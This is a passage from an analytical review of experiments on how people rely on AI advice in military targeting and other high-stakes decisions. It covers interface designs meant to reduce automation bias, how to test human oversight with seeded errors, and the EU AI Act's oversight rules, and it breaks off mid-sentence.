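A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, tests reliance on AI directly. Cadets and officers again played drone operators under high or low time pressure, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but high time pressure did not increase this effect. The setup is close enough to the conference experiment's that the two papers may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

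According to the preprint's abstract, moral decisions may be more robust to time pressure than researchers had thought, but there are other possible reasons why the deadline had no clear effect. The scenarios in the supplement combined details such as the target's importance, the risks to civilians, buildings and allied troops, and the consequences of doing nothing. Even 15 seconds may be a tight limit for weighing all that. The supplement lists only 15 scenarios of each type. If the conference experiment used the same set, participants saw every scenario four times and, in the 4-second block, may have remembered what they had decided with 15 seconds.

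According to the supplement, five officers who judged the dilemmas beforehand chose to attack 20% of the time. The cadets and officers in the conference experiment attacked in 60% of its dilemmas, three times as often if the scenarios were the same. The gap could be due to the five officers' expertise or to the task, since they were assessing scenarios for a study while the participants were making one decision after another in a simulation. The gap is much larger than any difference the researchers found for responsibility.

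### When the target stays in view

Trainee officers in Australia apparently took little notice of an AI. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, reported a choice experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a situation at once and estimate how much each affects people's decisions. In 2024, 81 trainees played gunners protecting a reconnaissance team in 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot or do nothing and let the clip end.

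Some clips had text labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects on a screen. A third of the clip versions had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones, and the rest had none. The labels described what was on the screen but did not recommend a shot. The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for 27 new participants, but the labels again had no significant effect.

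In the clear footage, participants made the right decision in 78.6% of clips with correct labels, 78.2% without labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. The difference between correct and incorrect labels is less than 3 percentage points, but with so few decisions the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the labels could have had a fair-sized effect that the experiment didn't detect. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article on the same experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, states that the labels had "no real impact", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

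Ignoring the labels was also sensible. Half of them were wrong, so they carried no useful information on average, and the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the labels because of this warning, or because people prefer to rely on what they can see for themselves. The participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments received equally uninformative advice after a similar warning, yet followed it most of the time. However, they had to remember a symbol that had vanished, while the Australian gunners could still see the stranger.

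A more alarming result in the Australian report is that participants appear to have shot too often. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that people hesitated to pull the trigger, citing accuracy of 96.1% when withholding fire was correct and 68.9% when shooting was correct. But these figures match the overall accuracy of 77.6% only if they mean that 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the shots were right. In that case, participants shot in about two-thirds of the clips, although only half of the strangers had a weapon.

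The report's statistical model supports this reading. When a stranger in military clothing held a camera and was labelled incorrectly, participants usually shot the person. They correctly held fire an estimated 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. The researchers attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape. A correct label could have prevented them, but the researchers did not use the model to test whether labels mattered more for the camera than for the rifle, which almost everyone recognised. The average across both objects could therefore hide an effect of labels in the camera clips.

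### Whether lethal stakes change reliance

Holbrook and colleagues show that people can rely heavily on an untested adviser even after seeing pictures of the children a mistake might kill. Their experiments don't show whether the thought of killing raised or lowered reliance, because no group did the same task without lethal stakes. The researchers could have asked another group to remember which photographs had a tick, with the same robot advising them and no mention of missiles.

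Participants were, however, less willing to reverse an identification if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies, which suggests that the stakes mattered. They were harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire. This could reflect a general reluctance to kill rather than a lower opinion of the robot's judgement when lives were at stake.

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, offers better evidence from serving personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

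This is by far the largest military sample in the group, and it suggests that higher stakes can make people less willing to follow an AI. Whether that saves lives depends on whether the AI's advice is correct. An operator who rejects a mistaken recommendation to strike a crowded building prevents a disaster, but the same reluctance may lead the operator to ignore a correct warning that a building is full of civilians. An average acceptance rate doesn't separate correct advice from wrong advice, or advice to shoot from advice to hold fire.

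Real operators may also place some of the blame on the machine. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by letting a system decide. The thought of killing could therefore make some operators check the AI's advice more carefully and others defer to it more readily. The small drop in felt responsibility among the Belgian participants is consistent with moral buffering, but nobody has shown that those who felt less responsible were the ones who followed the AI's advice.

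### Why cadets and civilians differed

The West Point cadets accepted less wrong advice than the young civilians did. Kahn and colleagues think that military training probably helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it, although Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presents training as the explanation. Every cadet in the study was already at West Point, so the difference could also reflect who chooses a military academy and whom the academy admits. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could test cadets when they arrive and again after a course on AI, with a randomly chosen group taking the course later.

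Familiarity with AI might also explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. They scored 0.41 on an index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public. They were also more sceptical of AI's accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. But when Kahn and colleagues included AI background and attitudes in their statistical model, neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, and cadets still had about 60% lower odds of following it.

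That result counts against a simple effect of familiarity, but a more complicated one is still possible. In the original survey, Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. If automation bias first rises with knowledge of AI and then falls, a linear model could miss the relationship.

Another possible explanation for the civilians' results is that many of them could not do the task or did not try. In the practice trials, they identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had no time limit and learned the right answer after each trial. The cadets got 77%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has no good reason to stick to their first answer. Practice accuracy was included in the model and had no clear relationship with following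 wrong advice, but five trials measure a person's ability only roughly.

The groups differed in other ways that the model left out. The cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. Cadets earned a small course bonus for taking part, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They took part in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, while the civilians took part in 2022, when most of the world had never used one. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task has not changed. However, people's experience with wrong answers from AI has changed. A new survey of young American civilians would remove the differences in nationality and timing.

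The Australian trainees apparently ignored the labels, while the American students and online workers obeyed the robot. These experiments differed in what participants could see as well as in who took part, so the contrast is not further proof that soldiers resist automation bias and civilians don't. To separate the two factors, researchers would have to give Holbrook and colleagues' memory task to cadets and show the Australian clips to civilians.

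"Trained personnel" also covers a wide range of experience. Only four of the 81 Australian trainees had been in combat and only ten had operated a remote weapon system, though most had played shooting games. The West Point cadets had learned a good deal about warfare but were still students, with an average age of just under 23. Results from either group might not apply to a sergeant who has operated drones for ten years, and Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with non-commissioned and more senior officers.

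### What a simulated strike can show

In a simulation, researchers decide at random who gets wrong advice, so they can find out whether a deadline, a description of the adviser or a clearer picture changes how often people accept it. They can also test whether alert officers can tell right targets from wrong ones using the evidence on their screens.

The acceptance rates are harder to apply to real targeting systems, because half of the advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong and nobody would knowingly field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications may therefore check the next one less carefully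 than a cadet who has seen ten, some of them wrong.

Mistakes in these experiments don't kill anyone, and it is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Fear of killing civilians might make a real operator look again, while fear for her own unit might make her accept the first warning she gets. Most of Holbrook and colleagues' participants reported that they took the task seriously, but that doesn't reproduce either fear.

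An operator also works under orders. If her procedures tell her to accept outputs above a certain confidence level, her reliance reflects a commander's decision as much as her own judgement. Kahn and colleagues interpret Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected combatants in Gaza, this way. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. An experiment on individuals would miss this cause even if it measured their reliance accurately.

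Rejecting an AI's advice can be as deadly as following it. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Researchers can measure how often cadets reject correct advice when they have seven seconds to decide, but they can't make the cadets believe that an aircraft is about to attack them.

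## Changing who judges first, and other design changes

An army can't control how frightened its operators will be, but it can decide when they see the AI's advice, how much of it they see, and which of the two checks the other. Most of the changes researchers have proposed are meant to make people think about a case before they defer to the AI. That thinking takes time, but researchers have clearly varied the time available only for the first change in this table.

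| Design change | What it adds to a decision | Experiments that varied the time |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges before seeing the advice | A second judgment in every case | Yes, with mixed results |
| The advice appears only on disagreement | A second judgment in disputed cases | None reported |
| A second person settles disagreements | Another person's judgment in disputed cases | None reported |
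| An alert marks important decisions but gives no answer | More thought at the marked moments | None reported |
| The person has to ask for the advice | A request, and time to read the answer | None reported |
| The AI checks the person and can veto her choice | Time to respond to a veto | None reported |

### Judging before seeing the advice

Officials who use a risk-assessment system usually see its answer first and then confirm or change it, so they may never form their own view. If an official has to judge the case before seeing the AI's answer, the answer can't influence her initial judgment, and she can then compare the two.

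Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the order of judgment in two online experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A scripted adviser, presented as an AI, gave the right answer for the first two defendants and the wrong one for the third. Half the participants rated each defendant before they saw the AI's answer, which they then confirmed or modified. The others first confirmed or modified the AI's answer, then gave their own rating when the answer was no longer on the screen.

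| Case with wrong advice | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating was right | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when confirming or modifying the AI's answer | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Chose "medium" instead | 43.2% | 46.1% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the two rows above it from 100%.)

People who judged first did much better than the other group until the wrong advice appeared. The share with the right answer then fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's share. Only 10 of these 74 people ended up with the AI's answer, while 32 chose "medium", so counting only the people who accepted the AI's answer would have missed most of the harm. The buttons may have contributed, because someone asked to modify an answer of "low" may choose "medium" as a compromise. A group that reconsidered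 its ratings without advice would have shown how much of the drop the AI caused.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine defendants and clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong about three of the nine. In those three cases, people who saw the AI's advice before judging gave ratings about 10 points closer to the wrong verdict, on a 100-point scale, than people who judged first. But when both groups then confirmed or modified the AI's answers, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice again reduced the accuracy of those who judged first to the other group's level. The first experiment supports this better than the second, because in the second people gave their own ratings on the 100-point scale but had only three options when they modified the AI's answer.

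Few people accepted the wrong answers outright in either experiment. Agudo and colleagues contrast this with RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Officials agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk reoffend. But these figures don't show how often officials accept the system's mistakes, because the agreement rate covers all inmates, and most may be low-risk cases that it gets right.

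Judging before seeing the AI's advice adds a judgment to every case, and Agudo and colleagues describe no time limit. The order seems to matter more under a deadline, since Swaroop and colleagues found that timers raised overreliance less among participants who had answered first. But an operator whose drone acts after 30 seconds might not have time to judge twice.

### Showing advice only on disagreement

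A system can save some of that time by asking for a second judgment only when the AI disagrees with the first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 online participants in Germany. Each participant judged 120 pairs of photographs: 40 without advice, 40 with the AI's answer shown from the start, and 40 with the AI's answer shown only if it contradicted theirs. The advice came from FaceNet, a neural network published in 2015, which judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

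The published percentages give the following numbers of mistakes.

| Mistakes per 1,000 pairs | Advice always shown | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, though people did better with either kind of advice than without any. Participants rejected the AI's correct advice 40.8% of the time when their first answer was wrong, but accepted its wrong advice only 16% of the time when their first answer was right. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, that is a RAIR of 59% and an RSR of 84%, so these participants distinguished right from wrong advice much better than the people who judged hotel reviews.

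Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, the overall effect was nearly the reverse. Participants rejected fewer of the AI's right answers because they had usually reached the same answer on their own. But they let through 28 of its wrong answers per 1,000 pairs, compared with 21 when the advice was always visible. If a person and an AI make the same mistake, nothing on the screen prompts the person to look again. The person may even take the lack of an alert as confirmation, knowing that one would have appeared if the AI's answer had been different.

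Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice might suit high-risk work such as passport control, where scepticism is valuable. Whether it does depends on which mistakes matter most. An organisation that wants as few wrong decisions as possible might prefer delayed advice, but one that employs people mainly to catch the AI's errors might not.

The AI contradicted participants on about 15% of the pairs. If each second look took ten seconds, second looks would add an average of 1.5 seconds per passenger. But the participants had no deadline, and the photographs stayed on the screen until they answered. An operator who needs 25 of her 30 seconds to choose a crash site would have five left to reconsider if the AI contradicted her, and the experiment doesn't show how she would respond in that time.

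### Giving the disputed cases to someone else

People are often reluctant to give up an answer they have already chosen. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

The researchers tested the tree on ten existing datasets rather than in a live experiment. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. The researchers calculated what would have happened if pairs of people who had judged without AI had used the tree. In these calculations, the tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

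| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Person with AI advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice, so it catches fewer of the AI's errors. This is a bad tradeoff if accepting a wrong output can kill someone and rejecting a correct one only causes a delay.

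The tree also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. People with AI advice didn't get a second person's help, which might have improved their results too.

Berger and colleagues did not examine time pressure, but a version of their model suggests what it might do. If both people are right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$, and their mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

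$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and people who are right 70% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. If a deadline lowers the people's accuracy to 60%, the tree's accuracy falls to 74.4%, which is worse than the AI alone. The share of disputed cases rises from 38% to 44%, so more cases need a second person when time is short. People with AI advice would probably be less accurate under a deadline too, so the tree might still be more accurate than they are.

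The two people could work at the same time to avoid the delay, but the organisation would then need both of them for every case.

### Marking a decision without giving the answer

An alert can tell an operator that a decision is important without giving her an answer to copy. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 working paper by Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, reports an experiment on such alerts. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, it involved about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, software showed players the best move in some games and only marked the moment as important in others. In the rest, players had no help.

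Recommended moves and alerts were both better than no help. Players who saw the best move did best at that moment, but they made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Players who saw only an alert improved less at the marked moment, but they also played better in the moves after it. Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move, while weaker players gained less from them.

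The researchers think that a recommendation makes people put in less effort, which leaves them unprepared when the help stops. One player admitted to getting lazy and following the recommended moves without calculating. Another possible reason players struggle without the help is that the best move can lead to a position they don't know how to handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses simulated chess games to compare recommending a strong chess program's move, which is chosen on the assumption that perfect play will follow, with recommending the move that gives the best expected result when a human plays on. Recommending the second kind of move should help if unfamiliar positions caused the problem, but players would probably still struggle if the cause was a lack of effort.

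The INSEAD Knowledge article advises organisations to use recommendations when speed matters, such as when a pilot has to avoid a mid-air collision, because people need time to make use of an alert. This advice is sensible, but the reported results don't test it, because the article doesn't give the time limits for the games or report a comparison between longer and shorter ones.

The chess software's task was also much easier than that of most AI advisers, because it could recognise critical moments very reliably. In the stadium case, an AI without information about the kindergarten's garden party has no basis for flagging the park for a closer look. The operator might then check the park even less carefully than she would without alerts.

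### Making people pause or ask

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, in which a design interrupts quick, intuitive decisions and makes people think more analytically. The best-known test of it with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who answered before seeing wrong advice did better and accepted it less often than people who saw it immediately, but no group avoided overreliance completely.

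Buçinca and colleagues also tested explanations that appeared only on request. Kokje and colleagues note that the 2021 results combine this design with the others, so it is hard to tell whether making people ask helps on its own. Kokje's group ran two further face-matching experiments and found little sign that it does. When 80 participants could request the AI's answer, they did so for 26.5% of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer was always visible. Participants who asked for the advice tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. They probably asked when they were unsure and least able to judge the answer.

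In the other experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it for 12.6% of pairs and were less accurate on those pairs than on the rest. This may have been because they mostly requested it for pairs they found difficult. Having to request the score didn't improve overall accuracy.

A forced pause is harder to fit into a short deadline. Suppose an operator has 30 seconds and needs 20 to compare the crash sites and 3 to respond. If the system shows her the map immediately but withholds the AI's choice for ten seconds, she can use the pause to compare the sites and still finish in time. If the pause begins after she has compared them and blocks her response, she needs 33 seconds and misses the deadline. A good proposal may then lapse without her approval if she is in the loop. If she is on the loop, a pause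 meant to prevent hasty approval instead keeps her from vetoing a bad decision before it takes effect.

### Letting the AI check the person

Christen and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that the operator chooses the crash site without a recommendation and the AI checks her choice. The AI would step in if the choice was clearly wrong or if it detected signs that stress was causing a mistake.

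They give three reasons. A human operator's mistakes may be easier to foresee than an AI's, as the lunar-landing experiment suggests. An AI can check a choice faster than a person can. And it is fairer to hold the operator responsible for a choice she made herself.

The first reason doesn't follow directly from the experiment, in which people predicted a human pilot's success. Christen and colleagues' proposal needs an AI that can predict human mistakes, which is a different ability. They require the AI to be at least as good at this as people are, but they report no experiment on such a system.

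In experiments by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, people exploited a machine's bad decisions rather than correcting them, which is another reason to doubt human supervisors. More time or a better display won't make a supervisor correct an error she has noticed and wants to profit from. A machine that gains nothing from the error could be a better check, but so could a second person with nothing to gain.

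How well an AI checker would work depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose operators choose wrongly in 10 of 100 cases, and the AI flags 8 of these wrong choices along with 9 of the 90 right ones. If operators can overrule the AI, and respond as the face-matching participants did when it contradicted them, they will correct about 5 mistakes and make 1 or 2 new ones, leaving about 7. If the AI's veto is binding, and always turns a wrong choice into a right one and a right choice into a wrong one, it will fix 8 mistakes and cause 9. That leaves 11, one more than the operators would make without the AI. With only 2 false alarms instead of 9, the binding veto would leave 4 mistakes and the advisory version about 6.

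Christen and colleagues return to the garden party to show how their arrangement would work. The operator sees the children in the park and picks another site, where more people are likely to die. The AI intervenes and recommends the park. The operator then makes the final decision and bears moral responsibility for it. She can save the children only because she can overrule the AI's veto. But if operators can always overrule the AI, it can't stop one who panics and is sure she is right. Christen and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide when a human may override a veto, but they don't say what the rule should be.

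An intervention also uses up time, which they recognise as a possible drawback. If the operator chooses a site after 25 seconds and the AI blocks it, she has five seconds to find out why. The designer must again decide what happens if she does nothing, because the bomb reaches the stadium if neither choice takes effect. Her original choice could go ahead, which makes the veto little more than a warning, or the AI's choice could replace it, which gives the AI the final decision.

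The rule for silence also affects who is responsible. An operator who overrules a warning can be asked to justify her decision. If a binding veto blocks her choice and people die as a result, she can fairly say that she chose differently. Responsibility might then lie with the commander who introduced the system or the company that set its threshold. Christen and colleagues call for protocols that settle this beforehand, because their moral argument for the arrangement depends on a person being able to act against the AI.

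## Testing a human check before relying on it

An organisation that has settled on a design still doesn't know whether its operators will catch its AI's mistakes. To find out, testers can insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the AI's output and see whether the operators stop them in time. The result applies only to the AI, task, deadline and group of operators tested.

### How to run the test

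The testers should begin by listing the specific errors the operator must catch, because "the AI's mistakes" is too vague. For the stadium drone, these might include a miscounted crowd, an outdated map and a badly predicted flight path. The list should contain only errors the operator has the information and power to stop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems in which a person can only halt the process from those in which she makes the final choice or takes part throughout. An operator who can only halt the defending drone can save the garden party, but the bomb then flies on towards the stadium, so counting her veto as a success would overstate what the check achieves.

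The test should use the real deadline and the real workload, including the chat messages and other drones that also need the operator's attention. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators destroyed far more cancelled targets in busy sessions than in quiet ones, so a test in quiet conditions could miss most of the problem. If an operator doesn't answer in time, the testers should count whatever the real system would have done as the outcome.

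Seeded errors should resemble the AI's real errors and occur about as often. If testers reverse a few answers at random, many of the errors will be absurd and easy to spot. Hua and colleagues avoided this by reversing their network's answers on pairs of faces that were hard for it. If the test runs on a live system, the software must block any seeded error that the operator lets through.

The testers then need to compare the person and AI together with each working alone on the same cases. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) shows why with a working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters judged job applications. By Collins's calculation, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone and 74.4% with an AI that was right 85% of the time. The AI seems to have helped the recruiters slightly, but they were still about 11 percentage points less accurate with it than the AI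 was alone. These figures are approximate because Collins derived them from a regression table and had to assume which kind of model produced it.

The organisation should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that people can justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible option. The organisation could require that operators miss fewer than 10% of the listed errors and that the check does less total harm than the AI alone. Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The organisation would then have to change the oversight, limit what the AI may do or give up the system.

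### Why laboratory catch rates may flatter

In several of the experiments on the use of force, half the advice was wrong. A deployed AI may err once in 50 decisions or once in 5,000, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

Psychologists have studied how people miss rare targets mostly with visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to the problem with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one such task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe report that people can miss 30–40% of targets that appear in only 1–2% of trials.

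*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets ($d'$) did not change significantly, so rarity mainly affects response bias. People who can recognize a weapon will therefore still miss more of them when weapons are rare.

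Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, so hiring experts may not solve the problem. Time limits made no significant difference either, but the tasks with short limits may also have had simpler displays. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) studied a situation closer to a supervisor's. Their participants saw a changing road scene only briefly, and they also often missed rare hazards.

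A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors in general. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* found that people playing a luggage-screening game on their phones were very poor at detecting the rarest items. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An operator might likewise catch most of an AI's ordinary counting errors but miss the one map in 10,000 that leaves out a kindergarten.

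These studies may exaggerate the effect for some real jobs. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that many operators never get. In a face-matching experiment that they cite, rarity had its usual effect only when participants got such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished. And searching an image for a knife differs from judging whether an AI's recommendation is right. It is safest to measure the miss rate at the AI's real error rate instead of using a figure from baggage screening.

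Seeding too many errors can make operators more alert. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, and students then found more targets in the ordinary trials. For half the students, all 50 extra trials contained a T, which raised the overall share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common and applied mainly to targets like the added ones.

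An organisation can continue seeding errors after the test, so that operators do their daily work under the same conditions as in the test. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls too low needs more training. If the organisation stops seeding, it should expect the catch rate to fall.

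Operators can also perform better in a test than in ordinary work because they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming participants improved their detection overall, though they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading seeded errors over ordinary shifts without telling operators when to expect them.

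Most experiments also end long before a working shift would. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second, with a much smaller rise after that. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, while a radiologist can study an image for as long as she likes. An operator on the loop is more like Mackworth's observers, because her chance to veto soon disappears too.

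The students in Becker and colleagues' experiment took only about 15 minutes to complete 250 ordinary trials. A test of a human check should last as long as a real shift, with errors spread throughout.

### A check that catches half the errors and does harm

Even an accurately measured catch rate doesn't show whether a check is worth having, because operators also veto correct decisions. In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. The operator catches half of the errors (10) but also vetoes 5% of the correct decisions (49).

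| | AI alone | AI with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors that stand | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions that the supervisor reverses | 0 | 49 |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 59 |

The check removes 10 errors and adds 49, so almost three times as many decisions are wrong with the supervisor as without her. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that a veto reverses the AI's answer and that all errors are equally serious.

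The supervisor is not careless, and her $d'$ of about 1.6 is fairly good, but right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of needless vetoes produces many mistakes. If missing an error and vetoing a correct output were equally bad, she would do best, with the same $d'$, to veto only the most suspicious outputs. She would then catch about one of the 20 errors and reverse slightly less than one correct decision on average.

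Usually the costs are unequal. Suppose that letting an error through does $k$ times as much harm as a needless veto. If $e$ is the AI's error rate, $h$ the share of errors that the supervisor catches and $f$ the share of correct decisions that she vetoes, the check reduces total harm when

$$k > \frac{(1-e)f}{eh}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.049/0.01 = 4.9. If an uncaught error kills someone and a needless veto only delays a delivery, $k$ is far above 4.9 and the check is worthwhile. With $k = 20$, the check reduces total harm from 400 units to 249. If a needless veto is as bad as an error or worse, as when an operator rejects a correct warning that a building is full of civilians, the check increases total harm.

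The required ratio rises as the AI improves. If the AI made only 2 errors in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor's rates stayed the same, an uncaught error would have to be about 50 times as bad as a needless veto. An organisation should therefore repeat the calculation after a major update to the AI, even if its operators haven't changed.

It can also change what a veto does, for example by having it send the case to a second person. If that person always decides correctly, the 49 needless vetoes take some extra time but lead to no wrong decisions. A second review may be impossible within 30 seconds.

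The same supervisor would look much better in a laboratory. If half of the outputs were wrong and she had the same $d'$ but no bias towards accepting or rejecting, she would catch about 79% of the errors instead of 50%. A report that gave only this catch rate would not show how many errors she would miss at work or how many good decisions she would overturn.

### How many seeded errors are enough

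An operator who catches every seeded error may simply have seen too few of them. If her true miss rate is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance that she misses none of $n$ errors is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. A perfect score on 30 errors therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%. The table shows what stronger claims would require if the AI errs in 2% of cases and each decision takes 30 seconds.

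| Errors seeded, none missed | Miss rate is below about | Decisions needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 5% | 3,000 | 25 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 | 125 |

Even one miss makes a large difference. If an operator catches 29 errors out of 30, the 95% upper bound on her miss rate is about 15%, so she would fail if the limit for that bound were 10%.

Testers can divide the hours of testing among several operators, but the result then applies to the group rather than to each operator. A team of ten could pass even if one member misses far more errors than the rest. The test must also include different kinds of errors. Repeating the same miscounted crowd thirty times can show whether operators recognise that miscount, but it gives little evidence of whether they would notice an outdated map.

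A decline in vigilance is harder to measure. At 120 decisions an hour and an error rate of 2%, an operator sees about two or three errors an hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 15% in the first hour of a shift to 30% in the last, testers would need about 120 errors from each of those hours, which would take around 50 shifts. A higher error rate would shorten the test but would probably make the operators more alert.

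Small samples also leave the net benefit uncertain. If the supervisor in the invented example had caught 10 of 20 errors in a real test, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The harm ratio needed to justify the check would then be between about 3.4 and 9. An organisation that considers an uncaught error 100 times as bad as a needless veto can accept this uncertainty, but one that puts the ratio at 5 needs a larger test.

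### What the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include some used in recruitment, lending, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a web edition of the amended text, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for it must be able to:

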